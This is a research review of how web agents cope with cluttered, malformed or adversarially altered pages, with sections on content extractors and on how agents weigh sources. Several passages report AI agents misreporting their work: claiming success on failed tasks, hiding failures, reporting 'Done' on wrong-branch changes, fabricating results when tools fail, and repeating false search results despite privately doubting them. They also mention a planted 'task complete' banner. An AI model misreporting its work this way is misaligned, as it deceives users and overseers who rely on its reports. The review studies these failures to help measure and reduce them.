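Even harmless differences in design can affect an agent. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) varied six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. It tested the default versions alongside versions with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read font, German text, and long, misleading or adversarial descriptions. One adversarial text was a banner saying that the task was complete. Seven agents attempted 15 easy tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs.

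The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% on its best page version to 4% on its worst. These averages leave out tasks that the model did not complete in any version, so the 63% overstates its general ability. Stronger models varied less. Across the themes and fonts, GPT-4o averaged between 78% and 84%, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 69% and 77%.

Single tasks varied much more. UI-TARS, a model that sees only screenshots, had to remove a saved place from a map. It succeeded in 93% of attempts in the default version and in all attempts with the unusual font, but never with the dark theme or long descriptions. Someone who tested only the default would have thought it dependable. The law of total variance shows why:

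$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid A)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid A]\big)$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $A$ is the version of the app. Repeated runs on one version measure only the variation within that version, not the variation between versions, which is the last term. For UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the standard deviation over all versions was more than twice that within a single version.

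Long text also led some agents to the wrong place. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app unrelated to the task in 3% of default runs, but in 40–45% of runs with long or adversarial descriptions. However, it succeeded at opening a requested page in 90% of runs with long descriptions, compared with 6% of default runs. Some of these differences are probably due to chance because each task had so few runs, and changes in content don't always do harm.

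Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested newer models on a wider range of noise. They applied 42 types to 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, and the other used Claude Opus 4.8. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded, and the drops in this pass rate were:

| Noise | What it affects | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | How the page looks | 16.0% |
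| Behavioral | How the page responds to actions | 23.1% |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean | 26.7% |
| Temporal | When information appears, including interruptions | 35.3% |

The temporal figure may be too high for websites because it includes incoming phone calls and phone notifications, two of the types that eliminated all successes. On the other hand, allowing three attempts can hide much of the harm. If noise lowers the chance of success in a single attempt from 60% to 40%, that is a relative drop of 33%. But if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three falls from $1-0.4^3 = 93.6\%$ to $1-0.6^3 = 78.4\%$, a relative drop of only 16%. The larger drop is the relevant one for a user who runs a task once.

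Visual noise lowered success least but changed the agents' routes most. Turning a run on a noisy page into the matching clean run took an average of 1.15 edits (steps added, removed or replaced) per step of the clean run. An agent can therefore complete a task despite clutter but still waste time on it. Noise also made risky actions more common. For the agent with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

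The agent software also mattered a lot. With the same GPT-5.5 model, one web agent's pass rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, while the pass rate of WebVoyager's agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. These differences make it risky to attribute an agent's robustness to its model alone.

### Clutter and broken expectations

The three benchmarks that include both clutter and failures give similar rankings:

| Benchmark by | Clutter or changed appearance | Failure or broken expectation |
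|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 8% (DOM noise), 15% (layout) | 14% (failing actions), 51% (unexplained double click) |
| Wang and colleagues, retail tasks | 10% (redundant text) | 56% (execution failure) |
| Wu and colleagues | 16% (visual) | 23% (behavioral), 35% (temporal) |

These relative drops support the idea that clutter usually does less harm than a failure, as one would expect, since clutter leaves the needed information on the page. But the researchers chose the strength of each kind of noise, and there is no common scale for comparing them. For example, Bai and colleagues could have hidden twice as many decoys in the HTML, or made 5% of actions fail instead of 35%.

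The ranking also depends on what the clutter contains. In one group of Yin and colleagues' faults, the agent has to find the right item among decoys, phishing emails and misplaced labels. The six main agents lost an average of 26 points on these tasks, not far below the 33 points they lost when they had to abandon a blocked path. How closely the clutter resembles the right answer probably matters more than how much text it adds. When the question is about a price, a log number is easy to ignore because it can't be the answer, but the $39 price of a sponsored kettle could be.

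In ordinary use, clutter could still prevent more successes overall than execution failures do, because it is so common. The worst fault in a benchmark may therefore not be the most urgent one to fix. Suppose that clutter affects every task and removes 8% of successes, while execution failures affect 6% of tasks and remove 56% of successes there. Clutter would then remove 8% of all successes, and execution failures about 3%. This comparison is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different benchmarks, one of which used deliberately harmful noise.

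### Claimed and actual success

Bai and colleagues also found that agents claimed more successes than they achieved, even on the clean sites. The gap was widest in the double-click settings, where claims outnumbered real successes by up to 5.3 to 1. At that ratio, at most 19% of the claims can be true. The ratio rises whenever agents complete fewer tasks but claim as many successes as before, so it doesn't mean that noise made agents claim success more often.

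A false report of success can be worse for a user than a reported failure. Suppose one agent completes 50 of 100 tasks and reports the other 50 as failures, while another completes 60 and reports all 100 as done. The second agent has the higher success rate, but its user has to check all 100 tasks to find the 40 failures, whereas the first agent's user already knows which 50 to redo. A user who skips the checks may wait for an order that the agent never placed.

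In Yin and colleagues' experiments, 75% of the six main agents' failed runs ended with the agent declaring the run finished although a required change was missing. When the server reported success but saved nothing, agents failed 70% of the time, with rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. They could have caught the fault by rereading the saved record. Agents that saw only screenshots more often failed visibly, for example by repeating an action without making progress.

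More capable agents may make fewer false claims of success but admit a smaller share of their failures. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent's claims of success were true 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. However, the stronger agent never declared a failure, while the weaker one did so 142 times. The published counts imply that the stronger agent falsely claimed success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed (90%), and the weaker one on 118 of 248 (48%). Two agents are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows that a more capable agent won't necessarily report its failures.

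The same problem occurs when no one has tampered with the environment. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents left an assigned review incomplete. In 52.8% of these runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have completed the review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. One suggested cause is training on tasks easy enough for agents to finish, because an agent that learns to do the work then earns the same reward as one that learns to say it has done the work. The two behave differently only later, when the work becomes harder but claiming to have done it is still easy.

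Agents can also mistake an intermediate result for the final one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it analysed overstated success. In one case, an agent made changes that passed 225 tests, uploaded them and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different branch (a separate line of development) from the one that the user's request tracked.

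Users notice some of these errors. Of the failure reports that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected from users, 10.3% involved an agent that misstated what it had done. One user found that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The true share may be higher, because users can't report false claims they don't notice.

A website's "Saved" message or order confirmation plays the same role as a passed test. It is usually right, but an agent can often check it in a step or two by reloading the saved form or opening the order history.

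## Tests of extracting content from cluttered and malformed HTML

Many agents never receive most of a page's clutter because programs called extractors first remove the boilerplate and keep the main content. Developers built most extractors for search engines or for collecting text to train language models, so tests usually measure how much of the right text they extract. Only a few tests measure whether an agent can then do its task.

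### Ways to find the main content

Rule-based extractors rely on articles having longer sentences and a smaller share of links than menus. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how jusText, an older tool, splits a page into blocks and judges each one by its length, its link density (the share of its text inside links) and its share of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Mozilla's Readability scores DOM elements by text density. Trafilatura applies rules about the page's structure and can fall back on jusText or Readability, while Resiliparse uses simpler rules for speed.

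Trained extractors learn from labelled pages to separate main content from clutter. In *Dripper*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to label each block of a page "main" or "other". Software then copies the chosen blocks from the page, so the model can't invent text. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the training labels for about 986,000 pages. The small models in *news-crawler-LM* (2026) learned from the output of rule-based extractors. Models trained in either way can reproduce errors in their training data.

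A language model can also read the HTML and write out the content. ReaderLM-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, converts pages to Markdown this way. Such models can repeat or invent text. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) avoids this by asking a model only for the numbers of the lines to keep. That model did better when each line came with its tag and depth in the HTML tree than with raw HTML or bare text.

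Finally, software can use the page's appearance to find the main content, which usually sits in the middle with the menus around the edge. This requires a browser to draw the page. Archives such as Common Crawl usually lack the style sheets needed to draw pages properly, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the large extraction benchmarks don't test screenshots. The evidence on screenshots comes from tests of agents.

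### A rule-based extractor on a small page

Suppose the page for the invented Alder K2 kettle has loaded except for its reviews panel, which shows an error message. A simplified version of jusText, with thresholds that are only illustrative, keeps a block if it passes three tests:

1. It has at least 10 words.
2. At most 20% of its words are inside links.
3. At least 30% of its words are stop words (here *a, and, for, in, is, it, not, of, the, this, we*).

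| Block | Text | Words | In links | Stop words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Home, Kettles, Toasters, Offers, Basket | 5 | 100% | 0% | Dropped |
| Description | The Alder K2 boils a litre of water in two minutes and switches off when it is empty. | 18 | 0% | 39% | Kept |
| Price table | Model, Price, Availability; Alder K2, $49, In stock; Alder K2 refurbished, $29, Sold out | 14 | 0% | 7% | Dropped |
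| Reviews panel | We could not load this part of the page. Please try again in a few minutes. | 16 | 0% | 44% | Kept |
| Advertisement | Sponsored: the Cedar C1 kettle is in stock now for $39 | 11 | 100% | 36% | Dropped |

The rules handle the menu and the advertisement correctly. But they drop the price table, because a table contains hardly any stop words, and they keep the error message, because it is a normal English sentence. The agent receives the description followed by the error. On the page, "this part" in the error meant the reviews, but in the extracted text it could equally mean the missing price. The agent may therefore tell the user that the price failed to load, although the server sent it.

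The tests filter errors by their wording, regardless of importance, so they would remove others. "Price unavailable" has only two words, and a stack trace consists mostly of function names and line numbers, so both would fail.

The real jusText is less crude because it also considers neighbouring blocks when judging short or borderline ones. But in a sample of pages, Li and colleagues found that it generally removed tables and often removed code blocks. Trafilatura converted tables to Markdown but sometimes lost the contents of cells. Resiliparse separated cells only with spaces and sometimes merged columns.

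### Scores on recent benchmarks

Extraction benchmarks compare an extractor's output with a reference text that contains only the main content. Precision $P$ is the share of the output that belongs to the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the output includes. The usual score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Liu and colleagues introduced WebMainBench along with Dripper. The benchmark has 7,809 pages in 46 languages, and 90% of them are random pages from Common Crawl. People marked the main content in the HTML itself. The score counts matching sequences of five tokens.

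In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) tested 13 extractors on newer pages, collected between September 2025 and March 2026. The benchmark has 1,497 pages for development and 511 for a final test, sorted into seven types, such as articles, forums and products. Its score counts matching single words in any order. The WCXB columns below are for the development pages.

| Extractor | WebMainBench, all | WebMainBench, pages with tables | WCXB, all | WCXB, articles | WCXB, products |
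|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 choosing blocks | 0.910 | 0.910 | | | |
| GPT-5 choosing blocks | 0.902 | 0.902 | | | |
| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.827 | 0.928 | 0.619 |
| rs-trafilatura | | | 0.859 | 0.932 | 0.670 |
| Readability | 0.654 | 0.595 | 0.674 | | |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.554 | 0.791 | 0.924 | 0.562 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.553 | 0.797 | 0.871 | 0.608 |
| jusText | 0.478 | 0.397 | 0.707 | | |
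| ReaderLM-v2 | 0.228 | 0.182 | 0.741 | 0.880 | 0.464 |

WCXB and WebMainBench give very different results for ReaderLM-v2, partly because WCXB scores matches of single words and WebMainBench scores matches of five-word sequences. If one word in ten is wrong at random places, about 90% of single words still match, but only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of five-word sequences do. A model that rewrites the page therefore loses far more on WebMainBench than one that copies the page's text. The many languages in WebMainBench probably matter too, since WCXB is mostly English.

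Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 the same simplified pages as Dripper and asked them only to label blocks, so the high scores of these 2025 models don't show how well they read raw HTML. Simplifying cut the average page from 44,590 tokens to 6,960. Of the 14,000 Common Crawl pages that Liu and colleagues measured, 21% had more than 128,000 tokens before this step. Dripper scored zero on any page that was still too long for it, and passing such pages to Trafilatura raised its overall score to 0.893. *AICC* (2025), which describes a training corpus built with the same software, reports a score of 0.818 on the same benchmark, perhaps for another version.

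Foley's breakdown by page type is more useful for shopping agents. Of the six systems with the highest overall scores, four exceeded 0.90 on articles, but none exceeded 0.67 on products. One reason is that some shops put the description in JSON-LD, and most extractors ignore this block of machine-readable data meant for search engines. On forums, some rules delete the discussion because they treat anything that looks like a comment section as clutter. Trafilatura scored only 0.575 on forums.

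Foley developed rs-trafilatura, the leading extractor, and tuned it on the development pages. It also led on the 511 test pages, scoring 0.903 to Trafilatura's 0.841, so tuning doesn't fully explain its lead. The reference texts may favour it slightly. Claude models drafted and reviewed them, one person made the final decisions, and pages where the best extractor scored poorly got an extra manual check.

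### Extracting records

A user who wants a list of kettles with prices needs more than clean text, because each price has to stay with its product. Kim, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *NEXT-EVAL*, tested this on 164 real pages with more than 12,000 records, such as product listings. The model had to give the address in the DOM of every element in each record. For a predicted record $P_i$ and a true record $G_j$, both sets of addresses, the score is

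$$\frac{|P_i \cap G_j|}{|P_i \cup G_j|}.$$

The evaluation gives partial credit for incomplete records. For example, a prediction that includes a kettle's name and price but misses its stock line gets two thirds of the credit. The evaluation pairs predicted records with true ones in the way that gives the highest total score, then calculates precision, recall and F1 from that total.

Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a version from March 2025, the same pages in three formats:

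| Format | Average tokens | F1 | Pages with an invented record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML without most attributes | 86,084 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Nested list of texts | 34,107 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Flat list giving each text's full address | 116,698 | 0.96 | 3% |

The longest format did best by a wide margin, so a shorter page isn't automatically easier to use. The flat list also made the task simpler, since the model could copy each address instead of working it out by counting through nested tags. The 0.10 for HTML therefore means that the model rarely gave the right location, not that it misread nine prices in ten. Wrong locations matter to an agent that has to click on an element, but much less to one that only has to report a price.

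Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, counted a run as successful only if the tool opened the page, extracted the right data and saved it in a usable file. On four sites with simple static pages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, succeeded every time, and scripts using Beautiful Soup succeeded in 93% of runs. Seven sites had static pages that were more complex because of nested tables, several columns and changing class names, not invalid markup. On these, Claude's success rate fell to 57% and the scripts' to 80%, while Simular.ai, an agent that operates a real browser, stayed at 100%. With so few sites, one that blocks a tool can change the result considerably.

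*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes existing tests of structured extraction as too small, too narrow or separated from the original HTML. A benchmark that starts from clean text can't measure how damaged HTML affects extraction.

### The missing tests of malformed markup

Researchers have rarely isolated malformed markup as a variable, so nobody has a good estimate of how much it lowers extraction accuracy. WebMainBench and WCXB surely contain many malformed pages, since most popular sites have some invalid HTML. But neither benchmark labels them, and their scores average over valid and invalid pages. Foley also saved the HTML a browser produced for pages that need scripts, and the browser had probably already repaired its markup.

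A rare direct test is in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022). The researchers removed all closing tags from small synthetic web pages but kept the elements in order. For example,

```
<div id="form"><div><input id="username"></div></div>
```

became

```
<div id="form"><div><input id="username">
```

WebN-T5-3B, a model trained on intact pages, completed 45.4% of its tasks on pages with no indication of where elements ended. The paper describes this as 6% lower than on intact pages, which is a loss of about 3 points if the 6% is relative and 6 points if it isn't. Either way, the model coped surprisingly well. The result is weak evidence about current agents, because the model is old and the pages were tiny. The model also read the broken text directly, whereas a browser would have repaired it first and could have moved content in the process.

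*LatentMD* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from Markdown written by language models. It examines 2,281 responses with an unclosed code block, among other Markdown. About 67% of these responses displayed incorrectly in each of four programs, three of them designed to be lenient. Some fetching tools convert web pages to Markdown, so a similar fault could arise in their output, but the study didn't test web pages.

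A proper test would introduce one fault at a time into otherwise identical pages. For instance, researchers could use the kettle table with the misplaced label "Refurbished:" to check whether the agent still matches $29 to the refurbished kettle. They would have to run the same page through several parsers to find out whether the parser or the model caused a mistake. StressWeb's DOM noise is similar, but it combines several changes, and the HTML may still be valid.

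### What shortening pages does to agents

Software for agents also shortens pages, but it has to keep the buttons and fields the agent needs as well as the text. Enomoto and colleagues compared several ways to do this on WorkArena L1, a set of 33 tasks in workplace software, and WebLINX, which asks agents for the next action on recorded web pages. For each of 59 steps on WorkArena and 42 on WebLINX, they had already identified a small set of HTML items whose removal made a successful agent fail. "Coverage" is the share of these steps whose shortened page still contains the whole set.

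Removing all text lowered coverage by 59.5 points on WebLINX (25 of the 42 steps) and by 30.5 points on WorkArena (18 of 59). Text was the most important single type of content on both, but tags and attributes mattered more on WorkArena than on WebLINX. On WorkArena, removing the `value` attribute, which holds the contents of a form field, lowered coverage by 22.0 points, and removing `id`, a name for an element, lowered it by 16.9. On WebLINX, the largest drop from removing any attribute was 16.7 points, for link addresses. A filter that keeps only visible text might therefore do reasonably well on public websites and badly on office software. The numbers of steps are small, so the order of the less important items could easily change.

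The methods differ greatly in speed. On WorkArena, fixed programs took less than a third of a second to shorten a page. Methods that rank elements by their similarity to the task took up to 3 seconds, and language models took between 14 and 106 seconds. The slowest model took longer than the 65.7 seconds an agent needed to complete a step with the full HTML. The best compromise was a program that a language model had optimised for each benchmark. On WorkArena, it kept about a fifth of the HTML and cut the time per step to 30.2 seconds, but the agent had 16% fewer successes. On WebLINX, it made steps about three times as fast, with 11% fewer successes.

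Schiepanski and Piël designed a more general method, D2Snap, that needs no training on a particular site. It merges nested elements, removes attributes with a low relevance score and drops the sentences least connected to the rest of a text. It leaves buttons, links and other controls as they are. GPT-4o then had to choose the right elements to click or fill in on 52 saved pages:

| What GPT-4o received | Average tokens | Success |
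|---|---|---|
| Full DOM | 139,780 | 42% |
| DOM shortened by D2Snap | 21,130 | 73% |
| Markdown with the controls inserted | 5,240 | 46% |
| Screenshot with numbered controls and their text | 3,780 | 67% |
| Text of the numbered controls only | 1,460 | 62% |
| Plain screenshot | 2,290 | 2% |

D2Snap may have raised GPT-4o's success rate from 42% to 73% mainly by making long pages fit in the model's context window, rather than by removing distractions. Of the 52 full pages, 22 were too long for the model. If all 22 counted as failures, GPT-4o succeeded on 22 of the other 30, which is also 73%. The comparison isn't exact, because the shorter pages were probably easier. A newer model with a larger window might gain much less.

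GPT-4o scored 2% with the plain screenshot because it couldn't give the position of a control precisely enough, so the score doesn't show that it couldn't read the page. With numbered controls, the picture added only 6 points over the text, which could be chance.

*Improving LLM-based Autonomous Web Agents with Filtering* (Guo, Koh and Li, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment whose findings are consistent with the DOM results. The experiment removed the half of the accessibility tree that a small model rated least relevant. On WebArena, this raised the success rate of LLaMA-2-70B from 1.97% to 2.96% but lowered that of GPT-3.5 from 6.65% to 5.84%. GPT-3.5 could already fit most of the tree into its context window, so it had less to gain from filtering and could still lose important content. Each change amounts to only about seven or eight of the 812 tasks.

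### How filtering can hide a fault

Every filter has to balance leftover clutter against lost content. Foley checked for short phrases that a correct extraction should include or leave out. Goose3 kept 49.5% of the wanted phrases and 2.4% of the unwanted ones, Trafilatura kept 69.5% and 6.6%, and Resiliparse kept 74.5% and 22.8%. An error message on a working page counts as neither wanted nor unwanted, so these figures don't show which extractor would keep one.

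The design of several methods suggests that they would often remove warnings and error messages. Dripper deletes the `header` and `aside` elements before passing the page to its model, so the model may never receive a warning at the top of a shop's page. It also deletes the attributes that hide elements, apart from class names, so an old price that the shop has hidden can look like a current one. Enomoto and colleagues describe a case in which methods that rank elements by similarity to the task dropped a control that the agent needed, because its label shared no word with the task. Such methods could also drop the message "Please try again" when the task is to find the price of a kettle, because the two share no words.

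D2Snap always keeps single-sentence text. In the best-performing setting, it removes 60% of the sentences in longer texts, rounding down to a whole number. It would cut one sentence from the two-sentence message in the kettle's reviews panel, leaving the agent with either the description of the fault or the advice to try again.

Optimising a filter can make it more likely to remove error messages. Enomoto and colleagues derived their coverage measure from successful runs, in which an agent rarely needs an error message. A filter could therefore delete every error message and still get a nearly perfect coverage score. Adding failed page loads to the training data would at least reward filters that keep them.

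A filter can also return nothing. WCXB includes 23 pages that have no content until their scripts run, and an extractor gets full marks on them for returning empty text. That is right for an extractor, but an agent also needs the reason the text is empty. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested extractors on tarpits, which are junk pages that site owners generate to trap crawlers. On one kind, which contains only a title, metadata and links, Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages, while two other extractors kept the text of the links. An agent using Trafilatura couldn't tell such a page from one that needs JavaScript.

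Losing information may generally do more harm than leaving clutter in. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which tested models on ordinary questions rather than web pages, missing or replaced input usually lowered accuracy more than added distractors did. But most pages an agent opens are intact, and there a filter only has to keep the right content. Suppose that filtering raises success by $g$ points on intact pages and lowers it by $d$ points on the fraction $f$ of pages that are broken. The net gain is

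$$(1-f)\,g - f\,d.$$

If the filter gains 3 points on intact pages and loses 50 on broken ones, it raises the average score by 0.35 points when 5% of pages are broken and slightly lowers it when 6% are.

The software could avoid most of this trade-off by sending the filtered text together with the status code, the amount of text it removed and any message that the page marks as an alert. That would add perhaps a hundred tokens, and the agent could then ask for the full page when something looked wrong. None of these studies tested this.

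### From extraction scores to finished tasks

An extraction score weights every word equally, but a task may depend on a single word. Suppose the kettle page has a 300-word description and the 14-word price table, and an extractor returns exactly the description. Its precision is 1, its recall is 300/314, and its F1 is 0.98, although its output omits the price a user asked for.

Extractors with similar scores can also produce text that differs in usefulness. On WebMainBench's pages with tables, Trafilatura scores 0.554 and Resiliparse 0.553. But when Li and colleagues trained models partly on text from pages with tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output answered 11.9% of questions about tables correctly, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura's. The two tests used different pages, and learning from a table isn't the same as looking up a price in it. Still, the result suggests that the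 score doesn't measure some property of the text that affects how well a language model can use it, such as whether the cells of a row stay together.

Small losses add up over a task, just as failed page loads do. If a filter keeps everything the agent needs on 95% of pages, and losses are independent, all the pages in a ten-page task will be complete only about 60% of the time. The agent may still succeed when content is missing, since agents in Enomoto and colleagues' experiments often worked around missing HTML. It may also fail on complete pages for other reasons, so its success rate could be higher or lower than 60%.

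Coverage is a better guide than F1 in one respect, because it counts only items that an agent has needed. Among the methods Enomoto and colleagues compared, those with higher coverage also had higher success rates, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the page each method kept. Measuring coverage on WorkArena took less than an hour, while running the agents took 232 hours. To build a similar measure for broken pages, researchers would need runs in which an agent noticed a fault and responded correctly. They would then check whether filtering had removed the sign of the fault.

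## Whether agents judge trust correctly on broken pages

After filtering a page, the agent has to decide how much of the remaining text to believe. On a damaged page, it has to judge separately whether the text is accurate, complete and current, and whether the site is safe to use. A fault that matters a great deal for one of these judgments can hardly matter at all for another.

Suppose the page for the Alder K2, an invented kettle, shows a price of $49, the words "In stock", and a stack trace where the reviews should be.

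| Question | What the trace suggests | How the agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price accurate? | Little, because the trace concerns the shop's software | Put the kettle in the basket and compare the price there |
| Is the page complete? | A lot, because a program stopped before it finished | Reload and look for the missing part |
| Is the page current? | Almost nothing, because an outdated copy can look perfect | Look for a date or open the live page |
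| Is the site safe? | Little, because honest shops leak traces too | Check the address and what information the site requests |

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far the trace should change each belief. Let $p$ be the agent's belief, before it sees the trace, that the page is sound in some respect. Let $r$ be the number of times more likely a trace is on an unsound page than on a sound one. After seeing the trace, the agent's belief should be

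$$\frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}.$$

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the page's text is accurate, and traces are twice as likely on inaccurate pages, perhaps because careless owners neglect both their software and their prices. Suppose it is also 95% sure that the page is complete, and traces are 100 times as likely on truncated pages. Then

$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{trace}) = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 2 \times 0.20} \approx 67\%, \qquad P(\text{complete} \mid \text{trace}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 100 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%.$$

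The agent should therefore assume that something is missing but still lean towards believing the price. An agent that gives the whole page a single trust score can't do both. The missing part may not matter if the user asked only for the price, but it matters a lot if they want the average review score.

An agent can also count one fault twice. The trace and the missing reviews have the same cause, so the missing reviews add little evidence about the price beyond what the trace provides. If the agent treated them as independent evidence with $r=2$, its belief in the price would wrongly fall to 50%.

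Models don't reliably weigh evidence this way. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which compares models' confidence with Bayesian principles, found that models' confidence didn't reflect how unreliable the evidence was. Incomplete but correct evidence raised their confidence slightly, which is reasonable when the missing part doesn't affect the answer.

### Visible errors and plausible mistakes

Agents notice an error message much more often than a wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, and injected one fault into the results of their tools. Some faults produced an explicit error, while others silently changed the result, for example by moving a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with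 a silent change. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own.

These rates imply that an agent's suspicion is weak evidence that a value is wrong. An agent is only about 2.2 times as likely to be suspicious after a silent change as after a correct result (58.8 / 26.8). If 5% of values were wrong, only about 10% of the values the agent questioned would be wrong. That share could be higher on web pages that produce fewer errors of their own.

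Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error signal than to the content. If this carries over to web pages, an agent will be most suspicious of the kettle page with a stack trace and a correct price, and least suspicious of a tidy page with last year's price, which is nearly the reverse of what the accuracy of the prices warrants.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether models accept search results that are tidy but wrong. They asked 14 models 418 factual questions, let them search the web, and rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. The models adopted the false answer 68.0% of the time when it was plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one. They adopted an invented name or an implausible number 36.9% of the time, and an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor,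 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted plausible errors about half the time on a subset of the questions.

Some of this trust is reasonable. Users who ask about a fact that changes often want the agent to rely on the web over its own memory, and the models did adopt false results more often for such facts. It is more worrying that when a model had answered a question correctly without searching, the false result replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that cannot change, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

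The models' reasoning sometimes contained the correct answer and an explicit doubt about the search result, yet their reply gave the user the false answer without a warning. Instructions to verify results made models less likely to adopt false answers in Yang and colleagues' tests, but a similar line in Kraishan's prompt didn't help models notice faults. This is probably because models could check the search results for factual questions against their own knowledge. An agent reading a price at an unfamiliar shop has no such knowledge and would have to open a second page to check it.

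Missing content is easy to overlook for the same reason. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a data service that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and an agent that then presents those 1,000 as "the records". Similarly, if a list of kettles on a shop's website stops after the first 20, an agent could name the wrong one as the cheapest even though every price it read was accurate.

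Some agents invent a result when a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6–26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently giving an answer it had never obtained. The rate fell when a second model checked the agent's claims against the tools' actual output.

### What makes a model believe a source

In an early study of this question, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected web pages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one passage from each side and answered yes or no. A passage's "win rate" is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

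Passages won mainly because they were relevant to the question. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references, more information or a neutral tone either had no effect or lowered the win rate slightly. GPT-4 was a partial exception, since its choices didn't correlate with one of the measures of relevance. All the models are now old, and the researchers told the models to use only the passages, so they couldn't check claims elsewhere.

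Wan and colleagues contrast this with research on people, who judge a website's credibility by its appearance as well as its content. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) summarises related findings that blur and poor typography make a page harder for people to recognise and a task seem more difficult. A person may therefore distrust a shop with overlapping text and missing pictures before reading it. An agent that receives only extracted text avoids that mistake but can't use appearance as a warning. Wan and colleagues left out page layout and web addresses and extracted the text with jusText, which tends to remove stack traces, so their results don't show how models react to a page that looks broken.

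Typing errors probably affect models less than one might expect. When *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added spelling errors to answers, a scoring system based on a language model gave almost the same marks until about 30% of the characters were wrong. However, marking an answer is a different task from judging a website, and a good marking system should ignore spelling unless it is part of the test.

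A source's name, by contrast, has a strong effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, and attributed each to an invented source. They measured how much the source changed the probability that the model chose a given answer:

$$\text{source effect} = P(\text{answer A} \mid \text{facts with sources}) - P(\text{answer A} \mid \text{facts alone}).$$

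The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the choice, even though repetition adds no evidence.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences for some real publishers and shops over others when the content was equivalent. Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled as coming from a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the name appeared. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that used its full name and in 53% that used its social media handle. Telling models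 to ignore their preferences mostly failed. Since models react to the form of a name, a site that imitates a well-known one could benefit from its reputation.

### When missing information favours famous sites

These preferences also affect live searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested 12 models on searches for products, hotels and research papers. It compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred Walmart's products, but only two preferred those of Target, another general retailer.

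They then compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. When a model chose exactly one of the two, it typically chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a site the model preferred and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. It chose the worse result 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

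Part of the gap could reflect differences in quality that the list of requirements missed. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the site names on pairs of equally good results, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. On average, every model in every domain chose a result more often when it carried the preferred site name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

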